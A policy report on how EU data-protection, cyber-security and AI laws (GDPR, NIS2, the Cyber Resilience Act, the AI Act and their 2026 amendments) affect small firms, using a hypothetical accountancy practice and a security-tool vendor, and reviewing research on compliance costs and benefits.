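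The member states agreed on a position on 21 October 2026 that replaces the EU entry point with one entry point per country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

A draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May apparently returned the notification deadline to 72 hours, but the October mandate proposes 96, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026). The member states have probably kept the Commission's high-risk threshold for notification, since the May draft kept it and Diario Sabemos reports that the October mandate also revises which breaches firms must notify.

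| | GDPR now | Commission, November 2025 | Member states, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to notify the authority | Unless a risk is unlikely | If a high risk is likely | Probably if a high risk is likely |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 96 hours | Reportedly 96 hours |
| Where to send the notice | The data-protection authority | An EU entry point | A national entry point |

The May draft would also have the EDPB publish two lists, one of breaches likely to pose a high risk and one of breaches that are not. Firms would still have to assess each breach themselves and document all of them, including those they did not report.

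### Whether small firms would gain from fewer reports

The higher threshold would save the practice a little work after a minor breach. The practice would not have to fill in a form about the misdirected payslip, or pay an adviser to check it. But it would still have to investigate, assess the risk and write the internal record, which is probably most of the work. The higher threshold would save no work after the ransomware attack, because the risk there is high.

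A lawyer at White & Case (2026) says the longer deadline would matter little to most companies, because a first report is always fairly general and the details follow later. This seems right for a firm with a legal department. A small firm attacked on a Friday evening would gain more, because its deadline would move from Monday evening to Tuesday evening, giving it two working days instead of one to reach a lawyer.

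A single entry point would help firms that report under several laws. According to slides circulated in the Council of the EU, an EU-level entry point is expected to cut reporting by up to 80%. The practice reports only under the GDPR, so it would still send one notice to one place. A firm also covered by NIS2 could benefit almost as much from a national entry point as from an EU one, unless it operates in several countries.

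Such a firm would still face different tests and deadlines. The Commission's proposal left NIS2's definition of a significant incident unchanged, according to Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, and CENTR notes that it changed no reporting deadline except the GDPR's. The fuller NIS2 notification and the GDPR notice are now both due within 72 hours. The proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours, so the firm would have to meet deadlines of 24, 72 and 96 hours after the same attack. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the business group DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the single entry point but also asked for one reporting form and an end to "fragmented reporting timelines". For a firm with few staff, a common form and matching deadlines would probably save more work than the choice between a national and an EU website.

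The main argument against the higher threshold is that authorities would learn less. According to the EDPB, one purpose of notifying an authority is to get advice on whether to warn the people affected, and the authority can order a firm to warn them. Under the proposal, a firm would contact the authority only after concluding that the risk was high, when it would already have to warn those people. A firm that wrongly judged the risk to be lower would tell nobody, and the authority might never find out. A small firm without a specialist is probably more likely to make this mistake.

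Authorities could also miss patterns. If an intruder got into a security provider with 200 small clients, each client might see only a minor breach. Today many of them would report it, and the authority could notice that they all used the same provider. With fewer reports, the authority would depend more on the provider's own report under NIS2. That report goes first to a different authority, and a small provider might not have to file one.

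The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor nevertheless backed both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in their joint opinion of February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. This may be partly because of the number of reports, since an authority that receives thousands about misdirected emails has less time for the serious ones. The law firm DLA Piper counted an average of 363 reports a day across the European Economic Area and the UK in the year to January 2025.

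The bodies that would lose the information support the change, which is good evidence that the loss is tolerable but not conclusive, because they would also have less work. The higher threshold seems acceptable for small firms if the EDPB's lists are specific enough for an owner to use outside business hours. The May draft gave the EDPB until nine months after the new rules start to apply to publish the lists. It would be better to have them ready on the first day, because until they are published each firm would have to decide alone what counts as a high risk.

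## Which cyber security and AI laws reach small firms

The GDPR applies to the accountancy practice because it handles personal data, whatever its trade. Whether NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act apply depends much more on what a firm makes, sells or uses.

Each of these three laws can apply directly to a small firm, which an authority can then fine for breaking it. A law can also affect a small firm indirectly, when it binds a larger customer and the customer writes matching terms into its suppliers' contracts. The small firm then doesn't answer to a regulator under that law, but it can lose the customer or have to pay damages if it breaks those terms.

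### NIS2 and its size rule

NIS2 generally applies to organisations that provide a listed type of service and are at least medium-sized, meaning they have 50 or more staff, or more than EUR 10 million in both turnover and balance sheet total. It covers 18 sectors, including energy, transport, health, food and managed IT services, but not accountancy. Organisations in scope must report significant incidents and take measures such as access control, backups and staff training. Their managers must approve these measures and can be held liable for failures.

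NIS2 covers some firms regardless of size, including providers of public telephone and internet services, companies that issue trusted electronic signatures, and providers in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. A four-person company that sells broadband to a few villages therefore has to comply.

A member state can also apply NIS2 to a small firm of a type the directive lists, for example if the firm is the country's only provider of an essential service or if its failure could seriously affect public safety. A ten-person IT company might qualify if it alone runs a country's ambulance dispatch system. NIS2 sets only a minimum, so national law can go further.

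Managed security providers are a listed type, but the size rule still applies to them, so a provider with 60 staff is in scope and one with 20 normally is not. The accountancy practice therefore cannot assume an authority supervises the company that monitors its laptops.

### How larger customers pass NIS2 duties on

Article 21 of NIS2 requires organisations in scope to secure their supply chains, including their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. If the practice runs the payroll of a water company with 300 staff, the company may send it a security questionnaire, require multi-factor authentication, ask for a phone call within 12 hours of any incident and reserve a right to audit.

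The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026) acknowledges that many organisations now ask their suppliers for extensive information in different formats, and that this can be a significant burden. If five clients each sent the practice 80 differently worded questions about the same twelve laptops, it would have to answer 400 questions.

Customers have good reason to ask about security, because an intruder can use a small supplier to reach a large organisation. But the customer decides how much to ask for and the supplier does most of the work, so the customer has little reason to ask only for what is useful. NIS2 requires the water company's own measures to be proportionate, but it gives the practice no way to refuse an excessive question except by giving up the client.

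The practice could write one dated set of answers and give it to every client that asks. The document would also help the practice show that its security is adequate under the GDPR. The practice should answer "no" where that is true, since a false "yes" could make it liable to the client after an attack.

### The proposed changes to NIS2

Under the January 2026 proposal, the Commission would write guidelines on how much information organisations should request from suppliers and in what format. Its stated aim is to prevent the "undue passing on of obligations" to firms outside NIS2. The guidelines would help the practice more than anything else in the proposal, but they would not be binding, so a client could keep using its own form.

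The proposal would also apply the ordinary size rule to DNS providers, which would exempt most micro and small ones. It would bring providers of the EU's digital identity wallets into scope, whatever their size.

Small mid-caps in the most critical sectors would generally become "important" instead of "essential" entities. Morrison Foerster's *Easing the NIS2 Burden* defines these as firms with fewer than 750 staff and either up to EUR 150 million in revenue or up to EUR 129 million in balance sheet total. The law firm notes that the change mainly affects supervision, not security duties. Authorities can inspect essential entities routinely, but normally act against important ones only after signs of a failure.

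None of this is law yet. In May 2026 the member states were about to start reading through the NIS2 changes, according to the Council of the EU's *Cybersecurity Act 2 progress report* (2026). Parliament has tentatively scheduled a committee vote on the accompanying revision of the Cybersecurity Act for January 2027 and a plenary vote for March, according to Tar and Newman's *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (2026). Member states would have another 12 months to put the NIS2 changes into national law, so small firms are unlikely to notice a difference before 2028.

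### The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK still has network security rules from 2018, which predate NIS2. The government introduced a bill to extend them in November 2025 and carried it over into the new parliamentary session in May 2026. According to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026), the bill would give certain managed service providers duties equivalent to those of the digital service providers already covered. The insurance broker Marsh Commercial says these new duties would apply to medium-sized and large managed service providers.

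The UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would usually exempt small providers, as NIS2 does. But its "critical suppliers" clause would let regulators designate a company whose failure could seriously disrupt the economy or society, even if it is small. Another clause, on telling customers about incidents, could help small firms that buy from the larger providers, because they would hear of an attack without having negotiated for notice.

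The bill reached the House of Lords in June 2026 and was due to enter committee stage there on 1 September, according to the compliance website ComplianceHub.Wiki. The site expected the bill to become law in late 2026 but most duties to take effect only around 2028.

Exempting small providers spares them a cost that some could not afford, but small firms probably buy most of their IT support from such providers. An intruder who broke into a 20-person provider could reach hundreds of clients. If those clients were all shops and accountants, a regulator would be unlikely to call the provider critical, so the clients would have to rely on their contracts with it.

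### The Cyber Resilience Act puts duties on product makers

The Cyber Resilience Act places most of its duties on manufacturers, because the maker of a security program can check its code and the buyer cannot. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the law applies to "products with digital elements", a broad category of hardware and software that connects directly or indirectly to a device or network. Websites and purely cloud-based services are usually outside the Act, but if a program on a laptop depends on its maker's servers, the Act treats that server side as part of the product.

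The Act entered into force in December 2024, but most of it applies only from 11 December 2027. From then on, a maker has to:

- assess the product's security risks before selling it
- sell it without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings
- supply security updates, normally for at least five years
- keep technical documentation, including a list of the main software components
- show that the product complies, and attach the CE mark

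The product must also process only the data it needs for its purpose. This partly fills a gap in the GDPR, whose rule on data protection by design does not bind the tool's maker. A maker would find it harder to justify including a working-hours report in a product sold only to detect intruders.

The reporting duty is already in force and covers severe incidents and flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). Makers report through a single platform, which ENISA was responsible for setting up (European Commission, *CRA reporting*). The duty covers products already on the market, even those the maker no longer supports. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* adds that makers do not have to search their old products for unknown flaws, which matters to a small company with ten years of past versions.

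The Act has no general exemption for small software makers. Micro and small makers may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. They must still send a first warning within 24 hours, but authorities cannot fine them for missing that deadline. For the most serious infringements, the maximum fine is EUR 15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, though authorities must consider the company's size.

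Makers of security products face stricter checks than most other software makers. A company that makes ordinary accounting software may assess its own product. A company whose software finds and removes malware may do so only if it fully applies recognised EU standards or an equivalent, and otherwise needs an outside assessment. Intrusion detection systems always need an outside assessment. The stricter checks are justified because security software has deep access to a computer, and an attacker who controls the software controls nearly everything on the machine. But the cost of an assessment is a heavier burden for a company that sells 400 licences than for one that sells four million.

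### Suppliers and users under the AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the "provider", which develops an AI system or has one developed and markets it under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses the system in its work. This report calls them the supplier and the user, to avoid confusion with the managed security provider. Most of the Act's duties apply only to **high-risk** systems, and most of those duties fall on the supplier.

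The supplier of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, write technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. The supplier also needs a quality management system, and must assess the AI system before selling it and monitor it afterwards. The user must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone competent, and tell employees before using the system on them at work. The user must also keep the system's logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

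Using AI for cyber security does not in itself make it high-risk under the AI Act. The closest high-risk category is AI that serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure, such as a water supply, but a recital excludes components used solely for cyber security. The 2026 amendments support this by defining a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to the health and safety of people or property, which an email filter does not do. A tool that could shut down a water company's pumps to contain an attack would be harder to classify, because the amended Act still treats a component as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

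### When staff monitoring becomes high-risk

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI intended to "monitor and evaluate the performance and behaviour" of workers, and AI intended for decisions on promotion or dismissal. A security tool that scores each employee's log-ins and downloads may be covered, depending mainly on the intended purpose its supplier states in the instructions and marketing.

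A supplier that sells a tool for detecting stolen accounts has a good argument that the tool evaluates log-ins, not employees. That argument is much weaker for a tool advertised for finding careless or disloyal staff. The supplier of such a tool also could not use the exemption for systems that pose no significant risk, because the exemption never applies to profiling, and scoring a person's habits is profiling. A security tool that inferred employees' emotions from their voices or faces would normally be illegal, since the Act bans emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons.

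A user can also turn an ordinary tool into a high-risk one. If the practice's owner started using the security scores to set bonuses, the practice could legally become the supplier of a high-risk system and take on all the duties of one. The amendments oblige the original supplier to help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody was to change its system into a high-risk one. Most security companies will probably put that condition in their terms, and the practice would then have to document, without the supplier's help, a model it did not build.

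### What the 2026 amendments changed

The Council of the EU gave final approval to the amendments on 29 June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. They took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The table compares the original Act with the final text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

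| | AI Act as adopted in 2024 | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the Act's list, such as evaluating staff | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| AI literacy of staff | Ensure a sufficient level, as far as possible | Take measures to support it, with no guaranteed level |
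| Simplified technical documentation | SMEs | SMEs and small mid-caps |
| Simplified quality management | Micro firms without partner or linked companies | All SMEs without partner or linked companies |
| Lower cap on fines | SMEs | SMEs, and small mid-caps except for banned practices |
| National test environments ("sandboxes") | Ready by 2 August 2026 | Ready by 2 August 2027 |

The delay lets suppliers wait for technical standards, which are late. It also means employees scored by a high-risk tool will wait another 16 months for the Act's protection, although the GDPR's limits on monitoring apply in the meantime.

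The AI Act's literacy duty has applied to every supplier and user of AI since February 2025, so most small firms are more likely to encounter it than any other part of the Act. The amendments soften the duty because, according to their preamble, the stricter version was an extra burden, particularly for smaller companies. The change is probably modest, since the original duty already took account of what a firm could manage. A sensible way to comply would be to spend an hour showing the practice's staff how the filter and the chatbot go wrong, and to keep a dated note of who attended. The Commission must also publish practical examples.

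**Sandboxes** let a company develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. SMEs get priority and can generally use them for free. A company that follows the regulator's guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the AI Act, but not from claims for damage. Sandboxes could be valuable to a small developer, but not to a firm that only buys AI tools.

The fine caps are the clearest allowance for small firms in any of these laws. A large company that breaches the high-risk duties can be fined up to EUR 15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, while the cap for an SME is the lower of the two. The accountancy practice's maximum would be EUR 33,000, compared with a theoretical maximum of EUR 20 million under the GDPR.

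### The accountancy practice and a company that sells a security tool

A second hypothetical firm has 15 staff and a turnover of EUR 2 million, so it counts as a small enterprise, like the accountancy practice. It sells a program that runs on customers' laptops, detects intrusions and scores unusual behaviour. The program includes a language-model assistant that explains the alerts. The firm also monitors the alerts for some customers.

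| | Accountancy practice, 12 staff | Security tool company, 15 staff |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2, directly | Not covered | Not covered at this size, unless a member state designates it |
| NIS2, through customers | Occasional questionnaires | Frequent questionnaires and contract terms |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No duties as a user | Reporting since September 2026; all product duties from December 2027, probably with an outside assessment |
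| AI Act now | AI literacy | AI literacy; telling people when they are dealing with AI, unless obvious; probably marking the assistant's text as AI-generated |
| AI Act from December 2027 | User's duties, if the staff scoring is high-risk | Supplier's duties, if the staff scoring is high-risk |

The difference comes from how far a mistake can spread and who can fix it, not from the tool company's three extra employees. If the tool company has 400 customers with twelve laptops each, one flaw in its program exposes 4,800 laptops and all the files on them. A mistake at the accountancy practice exposes the data of several thousand people, which is serious but limited to one firm. The tool company can also repair the flaw for all its customers, who can only install the update.

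The company may have to meet two large sets of duties within nine days, because the AI Act's rules on staff evaluation start to apply on 2 December 2027 and most of the Cyber Resilience Act on 11 December. Selling the tool before 2 December would be a poor way to avoid the AI Act's high-risk duties. The amended Act exempts a type of system already on the market only as long as its design does not change significantly, and the company has to keep changing its models as attackers change their methods.

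The vendor's cheapest option may be to separate the staff scoring from the rest of the product, or to limit the scoring clearly to compromised accounts. Either change would probably keep the tool out of the high-risk category, and small customers would have less to explain to their employees.

NIS2 would apply directly to the company once it counted as medium-sized, because it monitors alerts for customers. The two-year rule in the EU's size definition would give it some time to prepare. It would meet the requirements more easily if it had already answered its customers' questionnaires honestly.

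### Whether the laws overlap too much

Businesses complain that these laws require the same work several times, and the Commission partly agrees. DLA Piper's *EU NIS2 update* (2026) reports that the Commission's review of NIS2 raised concerns about overlapping cyber security requirements, fragmented supervision, and duplicated reporting and supply-chain duties. DIGITALEUROPE wants the proposed single entry point for incident reports to cover NIS2, the Cyber Resilience Act, the AI Act and three other EU laws.

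The complaint is largely justified for the tool company. If an attacker uses a flaw in its program to copy customers' logs, the company has to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act and tell its customers under the GDPR. Customers covered by NIS2 may want separate notices in the form their contracts require. If the tool were high-risk and the attack seriously harmed someone, the company might also have to send a report under the AI Act. The recipients need different facts, because the cyber security authorities have to warn other users of the program, while each customer has to judge the harm to its own staff and clients. The same few engineers would have to supply all of these facts while repairing the flaw.

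Tool companies can avoid some duplicate work under the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's, to the extent that the company's declaration covers them. The 2026 amendments only repeat this rule in the AI Act to make it easier to find. The company can also put the technical documentation for both laws in one file. It might still need an outside body to assess the tool's cyber security, even if it can assess the other AI Act requirements itself.

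The complaint is weak for the accountancy practice, which has almost no direct duties under these three laws but would have difficulty finding that out. The owner would have to learn that accountancy is not a NIS2 sector, that buying software does not make the practice a manufacturer, and that a security score can become a high-risk use if it affects somebody's pay. A single portal for incident reports would not help the owner work out any of this.

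## What compliance costs small firms, and what it brings

A small firm can spend time on NIS2 even if the directive does not apply to it, because the owner may need an afternoon to find that out. This kind of work rarely shows up in a firm's accounts, which partly explains why estimates of the burden on small firms differ so widely. Estimates of the benefits are fewer and rougher.

### The kinds of cost

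The **compliance burden** of a law is what a firm spends or gives up only because the law exists. The accountancy practice would want protection from ransomware even without the GDPR, so most of what it pays for device monitoring is not a compliance cost. The hours the owner spends recording what the tool collects and why do count towards the burden.

Some costs arise once, such as writing the first privacy notice or replacing an old supplier contract. Others recur every year, such as training staff, answering people who ask for their data, and paying an adviser to check the paperwork. Some costs that seem one-off also recur, such as an impact assessment that the firm has to revisit when the supplier adds a feature.

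Management time is easy to overlook because nobody invoices for it. A large company has a privacy officer to read a data-processing contract, but at the practice the owner reads it and cannot bill that hour to a client.

The hardest loss to measure is activity that a firm abandons because it is unsure of the law. The practice might reject a tool that scores unusual log-ins, even though the tool would be lawful with a proper assessment, and then miss a thief using a stolen password. But the law is meant to discourage some plans, such as recording every keystroke, and abandoning those is not a loss.

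### The fixed-cost argument

Many of these costs depend little on a firm's size. The table gives invented figures for what the practice might spend in an ordinary year.

| Yearly cost | How it arises | EUR |
|---|---|---|
| Outside adviser | Flat fee for reviewing policies and contracts | 2,400 |
| Owner's time | 60 hours at EUR 60 | 3,600 |
| Staff training | 12 people for 2 hours each, at EUR 40 an hour | 960 |
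| Records and requests | 26 hours of an employee's time at EUR 40 | 1,040 |
| Total | | 8,000 |

The total of EUR 8,000 is about EUR 667 per employee, or 0.7% of turnover. A firm of 250 people paying the same total would spend EUR 32 per employee. Economists call such a cost regressive because it takes a larger share of a small firm's resources than of a large one's.

The comparison overstates the gap by treating the whole EUR 8,000 as fixed, when training costs grow with headcount. At the same rate per employee, the larger firm would spend EUR 20,000 on training and EUR 27,040 in total, or EUR 108 per employee. If it also paid EUR 50,000 for a data protection officer, whom the practice probably does not need, the figure would rise to EUR 308. The practice would still spend about twice as much per employee, rather than about twenty times as much. The larger firm would have to spend nearly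 EUR 167,000 a year to match the practice's spending per employee.

The illustration also assumes that both firms do everything the law requires. A small firm that skips the training and never updates its records will spend much less than EUR 8,000, so a survey of actual spending that includes such firms would understate the cost of full compliance.

### Data became more expensive to keep

The best-known statistical studies cover roughly the first two years after the GDPR began to apply in May 2018. They predate language-model assistants and most of the court rulings on security and automated decisions. Several compare changes at firms under the GDPR with changes at similar firms outside its reach over the same period. If the two groups were moving in parallel before the GDPR applied, a gap that opens afterwards is probably due to the law.

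Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues made this comparison in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024, revised February 2026) for about 37,000 customers of one large cloud provider. They left out multinationals and compared European firms with American ones in the same industry. By the second year, the European firms' data storage had fallen by 26% relative to the American firms', and their use of computing by 15%. Because these falls are relative, both groups may still have been storing more data each year.

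The researchers used these changes to estimate how much the GDPR had added to the cost of keeping data. The increase averaged 22%. It fell steadily with firm size, from 29% for the smallest fifth of firms in each industry to 14% for the largest fifth.

The effect on a firm's total costs was far smaller. For service firms, the group closest to an accountancy practice, the cost of data rose by 20%. But data make up only about a quarter of what firms spend on data and computing, so that combined cost rose by 3.3%. Data and computing account for about 5% of a typical service firm's production costs, which therefore rose by 0.16%. For a practice with costs of EUR 900,000 a year, that would be EUR 1,440. Production costs rose by 0.62% for software firms and 0.08% for manufacturers. Demirer and colleagues put the total increase for EU firms in these industries at EUR 18.1 billion a year.

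The method measures only costs that grow with the amount of data, because only those give a firm a reason to store less. The figures therefore don't test the argument about fixed costs, such as an adviser's flat fee for a privacy notice. But small firms apparently faced a larger increase even in the variable costs, perhaps because larger firms have better resources for handling compliance. With fixed costs included, the gap between small and large firms is probably wider than 29% against 14%.

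The cloud provider's records also do not show which data the firms gave up. Deleting old customer lists that nobody used would protect people with almost no loss to the firm, but a firm that deleted its security logs early would find it harder to trace an intruder.

### Profits fell, probably not for long

Frey and Presidente (2024), in *Privacy regulation and firm performance*, studied the accounts of 276,638 patent-holding firms in 31 countries. They measured each firm's exposure to the GDPR by the share of output that its industry in its country sold to EU consumers, then compared more and less exposed firms before and after 2018. Their main analysis excluded EU companies so that other shocks to the European economy would not distort the result.

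Profits fell by 2.1% among technology firms with high exposure, while sales did not change. This suggests that the law added costs without driving customers away. Across all the industries in the sample, Frey and Presidente found no significant effect on profits or sales. The drop in profits faded in 2019, and most of the extra spending was one-off, such as on new IT systems, although wage bills also rose.

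*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022), an earlier version of the published paper, estimated that profits fell by 8% and sales by 2%. People still quote those figures, but the published paper replaced them with a much milder result.

Frey and Presidente's evidence on firm size is weaker than the cloud study's. The effect on small firms was about two percentage points worse when they measured size by headcount, but they found no difference when they measured it by sales. "Small" also meant below the national average in a database that over-represents large, old and productive companies, so few of these firms can have resembled a twelve-person practice. Frey and Presidente advise caution about the size results, and do not claim to have proved that the GDPR caused the fall in profits.

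### Products and suppliers that disappeared

A firm's accounts don't record the products it decided not to make, but app store listings give some evidence of them. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47%.

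The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed, so the missing apps included some that people would have used. The remaining apps collected less personal information, although that trend had begun earlier.

In October 2019 Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers. One in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch a finished app. More than a third complained that they did not know the details of the law. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the damage.

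There are serious reasons to doubt that the GDPR caused all of this. The law covers any app with European users, wherever its developer is, so the researchers had no clean group of unaffected apps for comparison. The French regulator, the CNIL, argues in *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper on the law's economic effects, that studies can mistake the behaviour of large private companies for the effect of the law. It says that this app study measured actions by Google Play. Those actions probably explain part of the fall but not all of it, since the surveyed developers themselves named the GDPR's requirements.

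Small suppliers can also lose customers when buyers become cautious. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites' use of outside technology vendors, such as those that provide advertising or measure traffic. In the week after the GDPR took effect, the websites' use of these vendors fell by 15% for EU residents. The websites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share relative to other vendors.

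Johnson and colleagues found that the overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018. Only advertising vendors, whom regulators watched most closely, still showed an effect. The same mechanism could still lose sales for the 15-person company that sells an intrusion-detection tool, even if it has done nothing wrong, because a customer who cannot judge a supplier's data protection may well choose a better-known one.

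### Newer reviews disagree about the size of the harm

In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a February 2026 review of research on new products and technologies, Martin and von Grafenstein concluded that the GDPR is having a significant negative effect on innovation in Europe, although they found that the research is thin and that some widely discussed papers have serious flaws. They had expected to find modest effects at most.

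One of the more careful reported results comes from ZEW, a German economic research institute. ZEW's data up to 2020 showed no overall fall in innovation, but firms shifted from wholly new products, whose sales fell by 0.9%, to products new only to the firm, whose sales rose by 1.8%. Smaller and younger firms drove the shift, along with service firms. A change of this size would hardly matter if it happened once, but it could add up if it continued, and the data end too early to show whether it did.

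*Unlocking growth*, a November 2025 study by the economists Decarolis and Firullo, is harsher. They reviewed existing research and surveyed experts, and concluded that compliance costs had reduced SMEs' profits and slowed data-dependent innovation. Amazon sponsored the work, as MLex's *GDPR needs 'risk-based' changes to combat heavy economic burden, study finds* (2025) notes, and has a large interest in lighter rules. The conclusions may still be right, but the sponsorship is a reason for caution, and a review of earlier papers shares those papers' weaknesses.

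*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a calmer view of much of the same evidence, treating the overall costs as real but modest. It describes the finding that small firms bear a heavier burden as "robust". That finding seems right in direction, since the cloud and profit studies both support it, but "robust" may be too strong because half the evidence comes from a sample that its own authors consider ill-suited to comparing firms by size.

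### What firms say about their costs

Surveys reflect ordinary small businesses more directly than studies of patents or app stores do, and their results are more negative. A 2023 Irish survey cited in *GDPRShield* (2025) found that 66% of organisations thought GDPR compliance had cost more than they expected in 2018. Many of them were small or medium-sized.

German surveys measure the GDPR's effect on innovation projects instead of its financial cost. In ZEW's 2019 survey, 35% of firms said the GDPR had complicated innovation, under 5% said it had helped, and 40% saw no effect. Professional services, which include accountants, were among the sectors with the most complaints. The industry association Bitkom has reported far higher figures since 2020. Each year, between 56% and 100% of its respondents have said the GDPR had stopped an innovation project or kept them from starting one, compared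 with 14% in 2019.

Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that the law's effects took time to appear. That may be part of the answer, but a share of 100% in any year probably also reflects how the question was worded or which firms were chosen.

In a 2024 Bitkom survey, 52% of respondents said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI, up from 34% a year or two earlier. In a ZEW survey the same year, 24% of firms in Germany's information sector said it had hindered or prevented such use. Many of the complaints to Bitkom were about getting enough data to train models. A firm that only buys an email filter does not have that problem, so these percentages are a poor guide to how the GDPR would affect the practice's use of AI.

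Official reviews consistently find that small firms struggle with compliance, but do not establish how much. According to the International Trade Administration's *EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) Recently Re-Evaluated*, the European Commission's *Second Report on the application of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2024) judged the law a success overall and called for more support for SMEs. The EU Cloud CoC's *Echoes of Synergy* reports that the Commission asked data-protection authorities for clear guidance without complex legal language, because small organisations typically lack in-house expertise. The EU Cloud CoC promotes a code of conduct for cloud companies and would have liked the Commission to recommend such codes.

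Demirer and colleagues cite surveys that put the average cost of GDPR compliance at USD 1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and USD 70 million for large ones. The lower figure is more than the practice's annual turnover. The firms surveyed are unlikely to have been typical of businesses with a dozen staff, so quoting the average as the cost to "an SME" would badly mislead a shopkeeper.

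Self-reported costs would be unreliable even with a better sample, because respondents have to estimate what their firm would have spent without the law, and few people can. If a firm bought multi-factor authentication in 2023, the owner might count it as a GDPR cost, a security cost or a condition of the firm's insurance. Owners also tend to remember a lawyer's bill more clearly than thirty scattered hours of their own time. When a firm says compliance cost "more than expected", the answer is hard to interpret without knowing how much it expected to pay.

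Surveys of this kind are reliable evidence that many firms find the law difficult and resent it. This matters because an owner who thinks the rules are hopeless may stop trying to follow them. But a policymaker cannot use the answers to work out how many euros a given exemption would save, or whether the money spent on compliance was wasted.

### What better security brings, and who gets it

Economists have studied what the GDPR costs companies much more than what companies and citizens gain from it, as the CNIL's *Event "GDPR: What Economic Impact?"* points out. The CNIL's *Cybersecurity Economics and the Benefits of GDPR* (June 2025) estimates that the duty to tell people about serious breaches has saved between EUR 585 million and EUR 1.4 billion in the EU through its effect on identity theft alone.

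The CNIL based its calculation on a survey of 6,394 people in six European countries, which gave the average money and time that victims lost to four types of identity theft. Victims of credit card theft, for example, lost an average of EUR 250 to EUR 534 and 7 to 11 hours. The CNIL assumed that 8% of people in the EU had been victims and applied that rate to the number of adult internet users. Using two earlier estimates that breach-notification laws reduce identity theft by 2.5% and 6.1%, it calculated a direct saving of between EUR 405 million and EUR 988 million.

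The rest of the benefit comes from trust. People whose card details had been stolen made 1.02 online purchases a week afterwards, down from 1.32. Researchers followed them for only 18 weeks, and the CNIL says it found no research on how quickly people return to their old habits, so it assumed that the effect takes years to fade.

The result is best read as an order of magnitude. Much of the evidence on notification laws comes from the United States, where such laws are older, and Europeans may respond differently. The CNIL attributes 82% of the savings to companies, but in its published breakdown the direct savings of individuals and companies add up to EUR 269 million at the low end, not EUR 405 million. The CNIL also enforces the law whose benefits it is measuring. But the estimate leaves out ransomware, the security measures that Article 32 requires, and the losses that people avoid when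 a warning lets them cancel a card in time, so the CNIL thinks the true benefit is larger. It calls its figure preliminary.

This benefit figure is not comparable with the EUR 18.1 billion a year that Demirer and colleagues estimate the GDPR costs, so the two cannot be used to conclude that the law costs far more than it brings. The benefit figure covers a single duty and a single type of crime, while the cost estimate covers everything in the law that makes data more expensive to keep. Neither figure includes the value of privacy itself, such as a patient's interest in keeping a diagnosis from the neighbours.

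Most of the companies that benefit from a firm's security don't pay for it. When the practice protects its payroll files, banks avoid having to refund defrauded clients, and shops keep sales they would have lost if those clients had been defrauded. Such side effects, which economists call externalities, are the main economic argument for a legal duty. A firm that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, because part of the damage from an attack falls on other people.

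The CNIL illustrates this with a model by the economists Gordon and Loeb. A company that would itself lose EUR 400,000 in a breach should spend EUR 60,000 on security if it considers only its own interests. If the breach would also cause outsiders EUR 80,000 of harm, the best amount for society is about EUR 75,000. If the harm to outsiders is EUR 800,000, the best amount rises to EUR 177,000. A firm like the practice holds little of value to a thief except other people's information, so the harm to outsiders could well exceed its own loss.

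An attack on one firm can also harm others. A criminal who gets into the practice's email can send convincing false invoices to its 900 clients and use the practice's computers to attack strangers. Paying a ransom harms others too, because criminals set their price by what victims are willing to pay, so a firm without backups helps keep ransoms high for everyone. As with vaccination, each firm that protects itself also protects others, and each is tempted to rely on the rest.

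The CNIL's *Cybercrime: what risks and consequences for personal data?* reports a December 2024 survey of 2,082 French residents, in which 41% said somebody had misused their personal data. About a fifth of those had lost money, EUR 740 on average.

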